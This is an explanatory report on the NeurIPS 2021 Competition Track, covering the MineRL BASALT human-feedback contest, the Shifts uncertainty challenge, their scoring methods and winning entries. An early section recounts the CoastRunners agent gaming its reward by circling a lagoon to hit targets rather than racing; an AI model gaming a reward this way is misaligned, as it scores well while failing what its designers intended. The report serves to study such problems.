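# The NeurIPS 2021 Competition Track: MineRL BASALT, Shifts, IGLU and the other challenges

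## The 2021 programme and the problems behind it

The NeurIPS 2021 Competition Track was a set of 23 machine-learning contests held alongside the 2021 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading conference in the field. Teams spent the summer and autumn of 2021 on tasks that ranged from modelling catalysts to playing the dungeon game NetHack, and met online that December to discuss the results. A few of the contests addressed questions that are also studied in AI reliability and in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend. These questions include how to train a system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula, and how far to trust a system on data unlike its training data.

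### How the competitions worked

Competition organisers supply a task, its data or simulator, and a metric for scoring entries. They usually add a baseline solution for entrants to beat and a leaderboard that ranks entries as they come in. Escalante, Guyon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Challenge design roadmap*, a guide for organisers, that part of the data stays hidden because entrants who can submit repeatedly and see a test score each time will soon fit their models to the test itself. They recommend two phases. During development, entrants submit repeatedly and watch a public leaderboard. In the final phase, each team submits once, the organisers score the entries on fresh data, and nobody sees the ranking until the contest is over.

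Keeping data hidden does not fix a badly chosen metric. Escalante and colleagues give the example of organisers ranking medical classifiers by error rate. This gives the same weight to sending a sick patient home as to asking a healthy one to take another test.

Douwe Kiela of Facebook AI Research and Barbara Caputo of Politecnico di Torino chaired the 2021 track, with Marco Ciccone as assistant chair. Proposals were due on 31 March, and NeurIPS told reviewers in its call to weigh the choice of task, the soundness and fairness of the evaluation, and the logistics. On 13 May, Kiela, Caputo and Ciccone announced in *NeurIPS 2021 Competitions* (2021) that they had selected 23 competitions from 46 proposals for the track's fifth year. Most contests were to finish by the end of October, before the online sessions on 13 and 14 December.

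The same three people edited the *Proceedings of the NeurIPS 2021 Competitions and Demonstrations Track*, published on 20 July 2022 as volume 176 of the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR). It contains 19 competition reports and 16 papers on software demonstrations. Four accepted competitions are missing from its table of contents: the Shifts Challenge, the Zero-Resource Speech Challenge, Machine Learning for Mechanical Ventilation Control, and the AI Driving Olympics.

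The gap matters most for Shifts, a contest in prediction on data unlike the training data. Shifts has no official report, so its history has to be drawn from other documents, mainly the paper that introduced its dataset, the contest rules and the entrants' write-ups. Some of those write-ups exist because Yandex Research's *Terms & Conditions* required entrants to provide a four-page technical report and reproducible code to win a prize.

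Safety was not a theme of the programme. The call encouraged proposals with a "clear positive societal impact", and the accepted competitions included brain-signal decoding, traffic forecasting, search among a billion data points and a form of chess in which players cannot see the opponent's pieces. This report singles out MineRL BASALT (Minecraft tasks judged by people), Shifts and IGLU (agents that follow building instructions) as the contests closest to alignment and reliability, but the chairs did not group them that way.

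The competition track is still running, and NeurIPS (2026) accepted 16 competitions for the track's tenth edition. One of them, on uncertainty and distribution shifts in cosmology, explicitly covers data unlike the training data. Judging by its title, the Steerability Challenge comes closest to the problem of goals that aren't written down.

### Goals that are hard to write down

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to maximise a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour. The agent learns only from this formula, even when the designer has written one that doesn't match what they wanted. The best-known example of such a mismatch comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about a boat-racing game called CoastRunners.

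Most people think the aim of CoastRunners is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well. Instead, their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

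This is specification gaming, which means scoring highly on the stated reward without doing what the designer wanted. In the contest's proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) attribute the problem to training that treats the reward function as the complete definition of good behaviour in every situation that might arise. They think it would be wiser to treat the function as one piece of evidence, possibly flawed, about what the designer wants.

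A better formula would probably have fixed CoastRunners, since progress around a track is easy to measure. Other goals are harder to measure. The quality of a summary, for example, depends on which details of the article matter, which varies by article. Shah and colleagues also imagine an AI assistant whose user asks it to buy a diamond necklace, without realising that she will then be unable to pay her rent. A human assistant would point this out before buying anything. Nobody could list in advance all the cases in which an assistant should check with the user before following an instruction.

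Their proposed answer is learning from human feedback, which means training on any information people give about what they want. This includes demonstrations, comparisons, corrections, hand-written reward functions and even the state in which people have left the world.

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to use demonstrations. A program records what people see and do as they perform the task, and the agent is trained to predict the action the demonstrator took in the same situation. The agent has no reward to exploit. Clark and Amodei expected imitation to help in CoastRunners because nearly all human players try to finish the race, and an agent that copied them would too.

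A preference comparison asks less of people. Someone looks at two pieces of behaviour and judges which is better, and a person who could not perform a task well can often still do that. To learn from such judgements, a training method needs some assumption about how they relate to the underlying reward. The BASALT proposal gives a standard one:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B)))

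Here R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of the two pieces of behaviour, and β measures how reliably the judge picks the one with the higher reward. If R(A) is 3, R(B) is 2 and β is 1, then exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(2) is about 7.4, so the judge prefers A with probability 20.1/(20.1 + 7.4), or about 73 percent. The probability is about 95 percent when β is 3 and 50 percent when β is 0. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 103 and 102 give the same result as 3 and 2.

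Shah and colleagues suggest that entrants use the formula to generate artificial judgements in an environment with a known reward, so they can test their code without hiring people to judge. Learning reverses the calculation. It starts from people's judgements and adjusts an estimate of R until the choices they made are as probable as possible. The agent then trains with that estimate as its reward.

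The method has since moved well beyond games. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as an important tool for deploying the latest machine-learning systems. The book's accompanying lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, traces the formula to Bradley and Terry (1952) and describes what it omits. People's preferences drift, even during labelling. They also depend on the question's framing and combine several qualities into one number. In complex cases they can be circular, which the formula cannot represent. If people usually prefer A to B and B to C, the fitted rewards must fall in that order, and the model will predict that they prefer A to C whether or not they do.

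### Why game scores are a poor test

Researchers usually tested such methods on games with a known score. They hid the score from the agent, trained it on human feedback, and then counted the points it collected. Shah and colleagues objected that many games reveal the goal, so an agent can do well even if it has learned little or nothing from people. They cited two experiments as evidence.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 48 Atari games without showing them the score. The only reward was a measure of surprise. One neural network condensed each frame into a short list of numbers, a second predicted the next list from the current one and the agent's action, and the agent earned more reward the further off the prediction was. The researchers also removed the signal that marks the end of a game, because that signal can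 be enough to teach an agent to play well. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a reward of one point for every moment alive is enough for an agent to reach a high score.

These agents still outscored random play in 70 or 75 percent of the games, depending on how the first network condensed the frames. In Breakout, for example, each broken brick leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict and so more rewarding, while losing the last life brings back the uniform wall the agent has seen many times. The agent therefore learns to break bricks and stay alive from curiosity alone. Burda and colleagues suspect that many games work this way because their designers are good at guiding players through a task.

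The BASALT proposal slightly overstates this finding when it says that curious agents tend to get high reward in Atari. Some matched agents trained on the score, but an agent can beat random play without scoring high, and in Atlantis and Ice Hockey the curious agents scored lower than random play.

The second experiment is harder to explain away. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, studied an imitation method in which a network called a discriminator learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. The agent's reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output and is higher for actions that look like the expert's. The researchers then fixed D at 0.5, so the agent received the same reward, log 2 or about 0.69, at every step whatever it did. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, this agent reached about 1,000 points, roughly a third of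 the expert's score. Without seeing any demonstrations, it outscored behavioural cloning, which learns from them.

An episode of Hopper ends when the robot falls, so a constant positive reward encourages it to stay upright, which is much of the task. Rewarding every step does harm where speed matters. Kostrikov and colleagues tested the same reward formula, with a trained discriminator and 600 human demonstrations, on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible. The agent failed completely because every extra step added to its reward.

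A score of 1,000 on Hopper is thus weak evidence that an agent has learned what anyone wants. Researchers could correct for some of this by running a control agent that gets no feedback and subtracting its score. Shah and colleagues preferred to switch to an open world such as Minecraft, where people pursue so many different goals that surviving is little evidence of which one a designer has in mind. This leaves no built-in score for ranking the entries, so people have to judge them.

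### Data unlike the training data

Replacing a written reward with a learned one introduces a different weakness, which Clark and Amodei recognised in 2016 when they considered inferring a reward for one game from many similar games. An agent trained on racing games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road never matters much, and apply that conclusion where it does matter. Behavioural cloning has a similar problem, which Kostrikov and colleagues call distributional drift. A small mistake takes the agent into a situation its demonstrators never encountered, where it has no example to follow and is more likely to make further mistakes.

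Both are cases of distributional shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the contest's dataset, points out that machine learning generally assumes the two come from the same source. Under that assumption, a model that does well on held-back data should also do well in use. In practice the assumption seldom holds, and performance generally gets worse as the shift grows. The shift can have quite ordinary causes. In Traffic4cast, another of the 2021 competitions, entrants had to forecast traffic across the change that COVID-19 brought to the roads, and for cities that were not in the training data.

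One remedy is to make the model robust, so that it stays accurate on the shifted data. The other is to have it estimate its predictive uncertainty well, meaning how likely each prediction is to be wrong. A model with good estimates may still make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, but it flags the doubtful cases so that they can be dealt with, as when a self-driving car hands control to a human, an example Malinin and colleagues give.

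Researchers had mostly measured robustness and uncertainty separately. They tested robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on familiar and shifted data, and uncertainty by checking whether the model's estimates could separate familiar examples from shifted ones. Malinin and colleagues thought the second test measured the wrong thing, because a model may handle some shifted examples well and fail on familiar data of a kind that was rare in training. Users need to know whether a particular prediction is likely to be wrong, and the unfamiliarity of the input is only a rough guide to that.

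They therefore gave the two remedies equal weight and judged them together. They reasoned that nobody can collect enough data to cover every condition a deployed system will meet, so robustness will sometimes fail, and that is when the warning matters.

An invented example shows how much the pairing can matter. Two models each make 1,000 predictions on shifted data, and a person has time to check the 100 most uncertain predictions from each. The first model makes 100 errors, but 80 are among the predictions checked, so the person misses only 20. The second makes only 60 errors, but its uncertainty estimates are no better than chance at identifying them, so the person catches about six and misses about 54. The less accurate model is therefore much safer when someone can check its predictions, but the more accurate one is safer when nobody can.

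## MineRL BASALT: Minecraft tasks judged by people

Minecraft is a video game in which players explore, gather materials and build in a world made of blocks. BASALT, the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks, set four tasks in Minecraft. Entrants received a short English description of each task but no reward function, and people judged how well their agents performed.

Seven of the thirteen organisers belonged to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), whose *NeurIPS MineRL BASALT Competition Launches* (2021) names them. Rohin Shah, who had completed a PhD there, led the team. The other organisers came from OpenAI, Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Eastern Finland and AIcrowd, the company that hosted the contest.

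### The tasks and the rules

The four tasks were:

- FindCave: starting on a plain, find a natural cave.
- MakeWaterfall: starting in steep hills with two buckets of water, make a waterfall and take a scenic photograph of it.
- CreateVillageAnimalPen: build a pen next to a village house and lead two animals of the same kind into it.
- BuildVillageHouse: build a new house in the style of the village without damaging anything.

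An agent ended its attempt by throwing a snowball, which in MakeWaterfall also counted as taking the photograph. The organisers chose goals that depend on ideas such as a scenic view or a matching style, which people recognise easily but find hard to define in code.

For each task, AIcrowd offered entrants 40 to 80 recordings of people attempting it. Each recording paired what the player saw with the keys and mouse movements they used, 20 times a second. The organisers also supplied a baseline agent trained on these recordings by behavioural cloning. On MakeWaterfall, the agent learned to walk up to waterfalls but seldom made one, probably because pouring the water takes up only a tiny fraction of a demonstration. It also had no memory, so it could not distinguish a waterfall it had made from any other.

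Entrants could use any method, including hand-written scripts and reward functions. The main restriction was that they could not take data from the Minecraft simulator beyond what the organisers provided. They could not use an agent's distance from the nearest tree, for example, even in training. Shah and colleagues explained in the proposal that real-world systems have no perfect simulator to consult. Training for all four tasks together could take at most four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback. The organisers hoped that scoring entrants on all four tasks would favour general methods over scripts written for one task.

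### From paired videos to a final score

The organisers ran each agent in Minecraft worlds not used for training, and recorded the results. A paid contractor then watched videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world and decided which had done better, or called a draw.

TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft developed for online games, turned these verdicts into scores. It represents each agent's skill as a bell curve, centred on the best estimate and wider when that estimate is less certain. After each match it uses Bayes' theorem to raise the winner's estimate and lower the loser's. An agent with few matches has a wide curve, so its rating moves quickly. In *BEDD* (2023), a later paper on the benchmark, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues contrast TrueSkill with the Elo system used in chess, which gives no estimate of uncertainty.

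Each agent received a TrueSkill score for each task. The organisers collected thousands of verdicts before the rankings settled, and the standard deviation of a typical score was still about 0.7, according to Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*.

To combine the tasks, the organisers converted each score x into

(x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

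and averaged the four results. Here μ is the mean of all the entries' scores on the task and σ is their standard deviation. The proposal had planned to divide by σ alone, which would have given every task the same spread. The trouble is that when all the agents perform about equally, σ is tiny and dividing by it magnifies noise.

This happened on BuildVillageHouse, where scores ranged only from 0.12 below the mean to 0.18 above it and σ was about 0.09. Dividing by 0.09 would have raised the leading team's score from 0.18 to 2, even though the uncertainty in its score was several times larger than its lead. Because the divisor had a floor of 1, the score stayed at 0.18.

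The top four teams and the baseline finished as follows:

| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | mina | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | 0.80 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.71 | −0.43 |
| Pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.21 |

KAIROS owed its win to the waterfall. Its other three scores average about −0.05, slightly worse than the typical entry.

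KAIROS also owed its win to the floor, which reduced the spread of scores on the cave, pen and house tasks. Dividing the published scores by each task's actual spread puts obsidian first with about 1.3, followed by NotYourRL with 0.9, mina with 0.7 and KAIROS with 0.5. Without the house task, the same calculation puts KAIROS third. The floor sensibly protected against noise on the house task, but it left the waterfall task with more weight than the others.

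Shah and colleagues say that another round of judging could plausibly reorder the top three. That is reasonable, because only 0.12 separates first place from third, while an uncertainty of 0.7 on each of the four tasks gives an uncertainty of about 0.35 on the average if the errors are independent. The organisers regard the gap between the top three and everyone else as large, but at 0.50 it is only about as big as the typical error in the difference between two teams' averages.

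### How the winners did it

KAIROS first tried behavioural cloning and another form of imitation learning, but neither worked well with so little data and computing time. The team instead combined learned parts with hand-written ones, as Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2022) describe in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks in Minecraft*.

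They labelled 81,888 images from the demonstrations with 13 labels, such as "inside cave", "at the top" of a mountain and "has open space", and trained a neural network to assign these labels. They trained a second network to imitate how the demonstrators moved. Since the rules hid the agent's coordinates, a third component estimated the agent's position from its actions, adding 0.216 metres for each video frame of walking. This estimate drifted whenever the agent got stuck, because the component kept adding distance that the agent hadn't moved.

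A state machine, meaning a fixed list of stages with a condition for moving from each to the next, tied these parts together. For the waterfall it worked like this:

1. The navigation network moves the agent through the hills.
2. When the image classifier reports a mountaintop, a script stacks some blocks to give the waterfall more height.
3. The script looks down and empties the bucket.
4. It walks the agent away, turns it round and throws the snowball.

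For the pen and the house, the agent searched for open ground and then replayed the building actions of a human demonstrator.

The waterfall task suited this design because a script pours water every time, whereas the cloning baseline seldom learned this rare action. KAIROS also won the prize for the most human-like agent, which contractors judged the same way as the main contest.

After the contest, the team compared its hybrid agent with behavioural cloning alone, an engineered agent that kept the scripts and the classifier but moved at random, and the human demonstrators. Seven judges made 268 comparisons, which gave average TrueSkill ratings of 20.3 for cloning, 24.2 for the engineered agent, 25.5 for the hybrid and 32.6 for the humans.

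Most of the gain over cloning therefore came without learned navigation. Adding learned navigation raised the rating by another 1.3, which is less than the uncertainty of about 1.4 in each of the two ratings. On the house task, the agent that moved at random scored higher than the hybrid. The hybrid beat people on the waterfall task, 26.5 to 24.4, but Goecks and colleagues attribute this to demonstrators who were not always able or willing to do the task as described, so it is weak evidence of superhuman skill.

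Team obsidian used almost no hand-written knowledge of the tasks. Its method, IQ-Learn, uses demonstrations to estimate the value of each action in each situation, including the later rewards that the action makes possible. The agent can then favour actions with high values. The values also imply a reward function. For example, if an action has a value of 10 and the situation it leads to has a value of 8 after discounting for delay, the immediate reward for the action must be 2.

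The team trained its agents on both the demonstrations and their own play, using a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next. This memory helped the agents sustain long, repetitive actions such as swimming. It also let them stay near the waterfall and end the attempt after pouring the water, whereas agents without memory tended to wander off. Of the three approaches, Obsidian's performed most consistently across tasks, with the best cave score in the contest and the second-best pen score.

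NotYourRL came closest to the preference learning that the organisers had in mind. The team planned to train a reward model on comparisons between short clips. Running out of time, it replaced human judges with three automatic rules:

- A clip of a human beats a clip of the agent.
- A clip of the agent beats a clip of random actions.
- A later clip beats an earlier one from the same attempt.

The reward model predicted these labels with more than 80 percent accuracy on all four tasks, but training on its rewards did not visibly improve the agent. The team suspected that the good and bad clips were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task. For instance, a model can learn that people play more smoothly than random agents without learning what a pen is for. NotYourRL submitted an agent trained only by imitation, which still earned the best pen score.

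None of the top teams used live human feedback, although the rules allowed ten hours of it. They relied on demonstrations, image labels and scripts, so we can learn little from the results about how much it helps when people correct or compare an agent's behaviour during training.

### Problems with the contest

About 300 people registered and made 271 submissions. MineRL Diamond, a sister contest with a fixed reward function, drew about 450 people and 1,190 submissions. Only ten BASALT teams entered all four tasks, and only about five used an original method instead of adapting the baseline.

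Shah and colleagues think the lack of a reward function was partly responsible, because entrants had no easy way to tell whether a change had helped. The public leaderboard should have provided this feedback, but it relied on judgments from entrants and visitors and never received enough of them. Its ranking was completely different from the final one.

About 80 percent of the paid judges' verdicts were draws, so most comparisons did little to separate the agents. TrueSkill also rates agents only against each other, so scores from different years cannot be compared.

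Automatic scoring would have eased several of these problems. When Shah described BASALT in a newsletter, a reader suggested automatically scoring simple parts of a task, such as finding water, and having people judge the beauty of the waterfall. Shah replied that anyone with an automatic score can turn it into a reward function, and the whole point was to create tasks without one. In principle, the organisers could have scored agents using simulator data that entrants were forbidden to use. Shah said they had considered this but did not come up with tasks they liked as much.

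### The 2022 contest and BEDD

Shah had also pointed out in his newsletter that YouTube has a vast number of Minecraft videos to learn from. OpenAI trained a model on such videos, called Video PreTraining (VPT), and the organisers built the 2022 contest around it. Entrants started with an agent that could already move around and explore, and adapted it to the same four tasks.

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) reports that the best entry, GoUp, averaged 0.73. Two human experts averaged 2.17 and 2.43, the baseline −0.32, and an agent acting at random −1.35. Including the humans and the random agent changes the scale, so GoUp's 0.73 does not show that it was better than KAIROS, which had scored 0.67.

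But GoUp won in much the same way as KAIROS had. It used VPT to move around and trained image detectors to find caves, animals and flat ground, while scripts did the building. KAIROS returned with a very different entry that learned from live human preferences. It finished at −0.36, slightly below the baseline, but won a research prize for following the intent of the contest. The two results suggest that scripts were still the easier way to win at this scale. They are weak evidence against preference learning in general, because entrants had only four days of computing on a single modest graphics processor.

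According to *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), the adapted VPT model took in only a short stretch of recent observations, which made it hard to carry out long plans for the waterfall, pen and house tasks.

Draws fell from 80 percent to between 28 and 44 percent, depending on the task. Better agents may have been easier to tell apart, but the organisers had also replaced their small group of contractors with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and required them to justify each verdict. Milani and colleagues acknowledge that the change of judges could have caused the drop.

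The same report says that ten teams beat the baseline in 2021, but ten is the total number of teams on the 2021 leaderboard, and only seven of them beat the baseline. It also gives a count of eleven for 2022, but that year's table lists eleven teams in total, and eight of them beat the baseline.

In 2023 the organisers released their data as the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset (BEDD). It contains 13,928 videos of people performing the tasks and 3,049 comparisons among 17 agents, including the two human experts. Researchers can match a new agent against the stored videos instead of repeating all the judging, which makes results from different years easier to compare.

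The judges also answered detailed questions, and their answers are more informative than the overall verdict. For example, GoUp created waterfalls nearly as often as people did, but did worse at choosing a location and taking a good photograph. Milani and colleagues encourage researchers to develop automatic evaluation for quick feedback but require people to make the final judgement.

### Minecraft agents in 2026

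*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results on the four tasks. In its agent, Mirror, a video model trained on human play generates the frames a competent player would see next. A second model predicts which keys and mouse movements would produce those frames, and the agent tries them. The outcome shows what those actions do, so the second model learns from failed attempts as well as successful ones.

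Mirror needed only five hours of its own play on these tasks, with no reward function and no record of the keys people had pressed. The researchers also tested a version that did learn from recorded key presses. They measured how often each agent succeeded:

| Task | Mirror, own play | Mirror, recorded actions | GoUp | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 82% | 91% | 36% | 95% |
| MakeWaterfall | 36% | 45% | 36% | 100% |
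| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Mirror is close to human performance at finding caves. The researchers compared it with eight other learned agents, none of which succeeded at the waterfall. None of the learned agents, including Mirror, completed a pen or a house, and GoUp's successes on those tasks came from its scripts. The agents' percentages correspond to eleven attempts per task, so the two versions of Mirror differ by one success on caves and one on waterfalls.

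Success rates also don't capture much of what BASALT was meant to measure. GoUp completed a house in 91 percent of attempts, close to the human rate, but the judges in 2022 scored its houses at 1.11, compared with 2.28 and 2.34 for the two experts' houses.

In August 2026, *MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues) tested language models on similar building work, using 723 construction tasks such as building an arch bridge. Programs checked the results for accuracy, physical plausibility and a sensible building order. GPT-5 mini did best, meeting every requirement on 39.6 percent of the tasks, just ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with 38.3 percent. Two people with graduate degrees in construction engineering scored about 90 percent on a sample of 25 tasks.

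The models did better when a task reduced to arithmetic. When asked for the largest possible cabin from 56 planks, they often found that a hollow cube four blocks wide uses exactly 4³ − 2³ = 56, which neither engineer found. All the models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. They also worked under different conditions from BASALT agents. They wrote code that called ready-made building commands, which made the work easier, but they never saw the screen.

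## Shifts: prediction on data unlike the training data

Entrants in the Shifts Challenge had to supply an uncertainty estimate with every prediction. Yandex Research, part of the Russian technology company Yandex, organised the contest with researchers at Oxford and Cambridge. Andrey Malinin of Yandex led it.

Most earlier research used small image datasets with artificial shifts, such as added noise. Malinin argued in Yandex Research's launch announcement, *Shifts Challenge at NeurIPS 2021*, that good results on such datasets often don't carry over to large industrial tasks. Yandex had data from such tasks because it ran a weather service, a translation service and a fleet of self-driving cars, each of which supplied the data for one track.

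### What entrants had to predict

In the weather track, entrants predicted the air temperature two metres above the ground at a given place and time. Each row of data had 123 inputs, including the height of the sun and the forecasts of three existing weather models, so the task was largely to correct those forecasts. The true temperatures came from about 8,000 weather stations. The full dataset had 10 million rows, covering September 2018 to September 2019.

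In the translation track, entrants trained models on news and parliamentary text to translate English into Russian. The shifted test used Reddit comments with a lot of slang, emojis and missing punctuation. Yandex's editors corrected the comments before translators wrote the reference translations, but the models had to translate the uncorrected text. A model could output several translations for each input, each with a confidence weight.

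In the motion track, entrants used five seconds of traffic data to predict where a vehicle would go in the next five. The input gave the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, along with a map of lanes, crossings and traffic lights. Entrants predicted up to five possible routes of 25 positions each, with confidences adding up to one, and gave a single uncertainty score for the whole prediction. Yandex had oversampled scenes where its own system made mistakes, so errors on this data are probably larger than in ordinary driving.

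Malinin and colleagues divided the data as follows:

| Track | Training | Familiar final test | Shifted development data | Shifted final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 3.1 million rows from tropical, dry and mild climates, September 2018 to 8 April 2019 | 561,105 rows, same climates and dates | 50,000 rows from snow climates, 8 July to 1 September 2019 | 576,626 rows from snow and polar climates, 14 May to 8 July 2019 |
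| Translation | 62 million sentence pairs, mainly news and parliament | 3,000 sentences of news | 1,362 sentences from Reddit | 3,063 new sentences from Reddit |
| Motion | 388,406 scenes from Moscow in dry weather | 26,865 scenes, same conditions | 9,569 scenes from Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin, including rain and snow | 9,939 scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, including rain and snow |

Entrants also had development data that matched the training conditions. In the weather and motion tracks, the final shifted test data differed from both the training data and the shifted development data, so tuning a model to the development data was not enough.

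The final score covered both familiar and shifted data, and entrants did not know which examples were shifted. Shifted examples made up about half of the weather and translation tests. The published averages imply that they made up only about a fifth of the motion prediction test, so a team could do well in that track largely by predicting the familiar Moscow traffic.

### The error-retention curve

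The contest score imagines that a person takes over the most doubtful cases and always gets them right. The calculation has four steps:

1. Sort the predictions from least to most uncertain, using the model's own estimates.
2. Start with the correct answer in every case, so that the error is zero.
3. Put the model's predictions back one at a time, least uncertain first. After each one, calculate the mean error over the whole set, counting the other answers as correct.
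4. Plot the mean error against the share of predictions kept, and measure the area under this error-retention curve.

A smaller area is better. Suppose a model makes four predictions with squared errors of 0, 1, 4 and 9. The mean error is 3.5 whatever uncertainty estimates come with them, but the curve depends on their order:

| Share of predictions kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
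| Worst errors most uncertain | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 3.5 | 0.81 |
| Worst errors least uncertain | 0 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.69 |

If the order is random, the average area is half the mean error, or 1.75 here.

This combined number does not show whether a gain came from better accuracy or better uncertainty estimates. A model with a mean error of only 1.625 and random uncertainty estimates would also have an average area of 0.81. The two models would tie, but which one is safer depends on whether anyone can check their predictions.

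Malinin and colleagues recognised a related problem, which is that the area depends much more on accuracy than on uncertainty when most errors are about the same size. They therefore also measured how well the uncertainty estimates separated acceptable predictions, such as temperatures within one degree, from unacceptable ones. But only the area counted towards the ranking under the rules in Yandex Research's *Weather Prediction*.

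Each track needed its own measure of error. The weather track used the squared error in degrees. The translation track used 100 minus GLEU, a score for how closely a translation's wording matches that of a human translation.

For motion, the obvious choice was the average distance between the predicted and true positions, weighted by the confidence in each route. Malinin and colleagues showed that a model can minimise this by always giving a single compromise route. At a T-junction, where a car may turn left or right, the compromise is to drive straight on. They instead introduced a measure called corrected negative log-likelihood (cNLL), which for one prediction simplifies to

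cNLL = −ln(Σ cᵢ exp(−Dᵢ/2))

Here cᵢ is the confidence in route i, and Dᵢ is the sum of the squared distances, in metres, between its 25 positions and the true ones. A single route that is one metre off at every position has a D of 25 and a cNLL of 12.5. If a model predicts a left turn and a right turn with a confidence of 0.5 each, and one of them is exactly right, the cNLL is only ln 2, about 0.69. Hedging between two real possibilities therefore raises the cNLL only a little, while predicting a route that no car would take raises it a lot.

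### How the baselines performed

The organisers built their baselines from ensembles, which are groups of models trained separately on the same task. Each model picks up different accidental patterns from the training data, so averaging their predictions cancels some of the resulting mistakes. The models' disagreement is also a measure of uncertainty.

The weather ensemble had ten models made of decision trees. Each predicted a temperature and a variance, which is an estimate of the noise. If two such models predict 10°C and 14°C, each with a variance of 1, the variance between the two temperatures contributes 4 and the estimated noise contributes 1, for a total uncertainty of 5.

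Malinin and colleagues reported these results on the final test data:

| Track and error measure | Model | Familiar | Shifted | Area, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, root-mean-square error in °C | Single | 1.60 | 2.60 | 2.320 |
| | Ensemble of 10 | 1.52 | 2.37 | 1.335 |
| Translation, GLEU (higher is better) | Single | 30.4 | 23.2 | 34.80 |
| | Ensemble of 3 | 30.9 | 23.6 | 34.57 |
| Motion, cNLL | Single | 60.2 | 98.8 | 12.91 |
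| | Ensemble of 5 | 57.8 | 95.0 | 10.57 |

Every model did worse on the shifted data, but shift was not the only reason. In a separate weather experiment, the organisers added the missing climates and dates to the training data. The ensemble's error on the shifted test fell from 2.37 to 2.04 degrees, still above the 1.52 it achieved on unshifted data. About 60 percent of the gap remained, presumably because temperatures in those places and seasons are harder to predict.

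Ensembles improved the weather score mainly through better uncertainty estimates. Mean squared error fell by about 14 percent and the area by 42 percent. The single models' area of 2.320 is almost exactly half their mean squared error, so by this measure their uncertainty estimates were barely better than a random ordering.

In translation, the ensemble's area was only about 5 percent below what a random order would give, compared with about 68 percent below in motion prediction. Some of the motion prediction result was probably easy to achieve, because about half of the vehicles were stationary and a model can safely give them a low uncertainty.

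The organisers also tested whether uncertainty could identify shifted data. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen shifted example had a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so random guessing would score 50 percent. The motion ensemble scored 52 percent, although its uncertainty estimates were good at finding errors. In the weather track, a measure based only on the models' disagreement scored 80 percent, compared with 66 percent for total uncertainty, but total uncertainty was better at finding unacceptable predictions. The right measure therefore depends on whether the user wants to detect unfamiliar conditions or likely mistakes.

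### The results and the winning methods

Fifty participants from 13 countries took part in the development phase, and 17 teams or individuals continued to the evaluation phase, according to Yandex Research's *Outcomes of the Shifts Challenge*. Ivan Bondarenko won the weather track and Alexei Postnikov of SBTeam won the motion track. Each first prize was worth $5,000.

Nobody won the translation track because no entry beat the baseline. One likely reason is that better uncertainty estimates alone could improve the score only slightly, so entrants needed a better translation system. The baseline models were already large and took about two days to train on eight GPUs.

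#### Weather

Bondarenko (2021), in *More layers! End-to-end regression and uncertainty on tabular data with deep learning*, replaced the decision trees with an ensemble of 20 neural networks, each 18 layers deep. Each network predicts a temperature μ and a standard deviation σ, and training minimises the following loss, apart from a constant:

ln σ + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

Here y is the true temperature. If the prediction is three units off, a σ of 1 gives a loss of 4.5 and a σ of 3 gives a loss of 1.6. If the prediction is exactly right, the losses are 0 and 1.1, respectively. The average loss is therefore lowest when σ is large for predictions that are likely to be far off and small for the others.

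The networks also learned an easier task, grouping examples by broad temperature range. After the twelfth layer, training moved examples from the same range closer together and examples from different ranges further apart. The last six layers then predicted the exact temperature.

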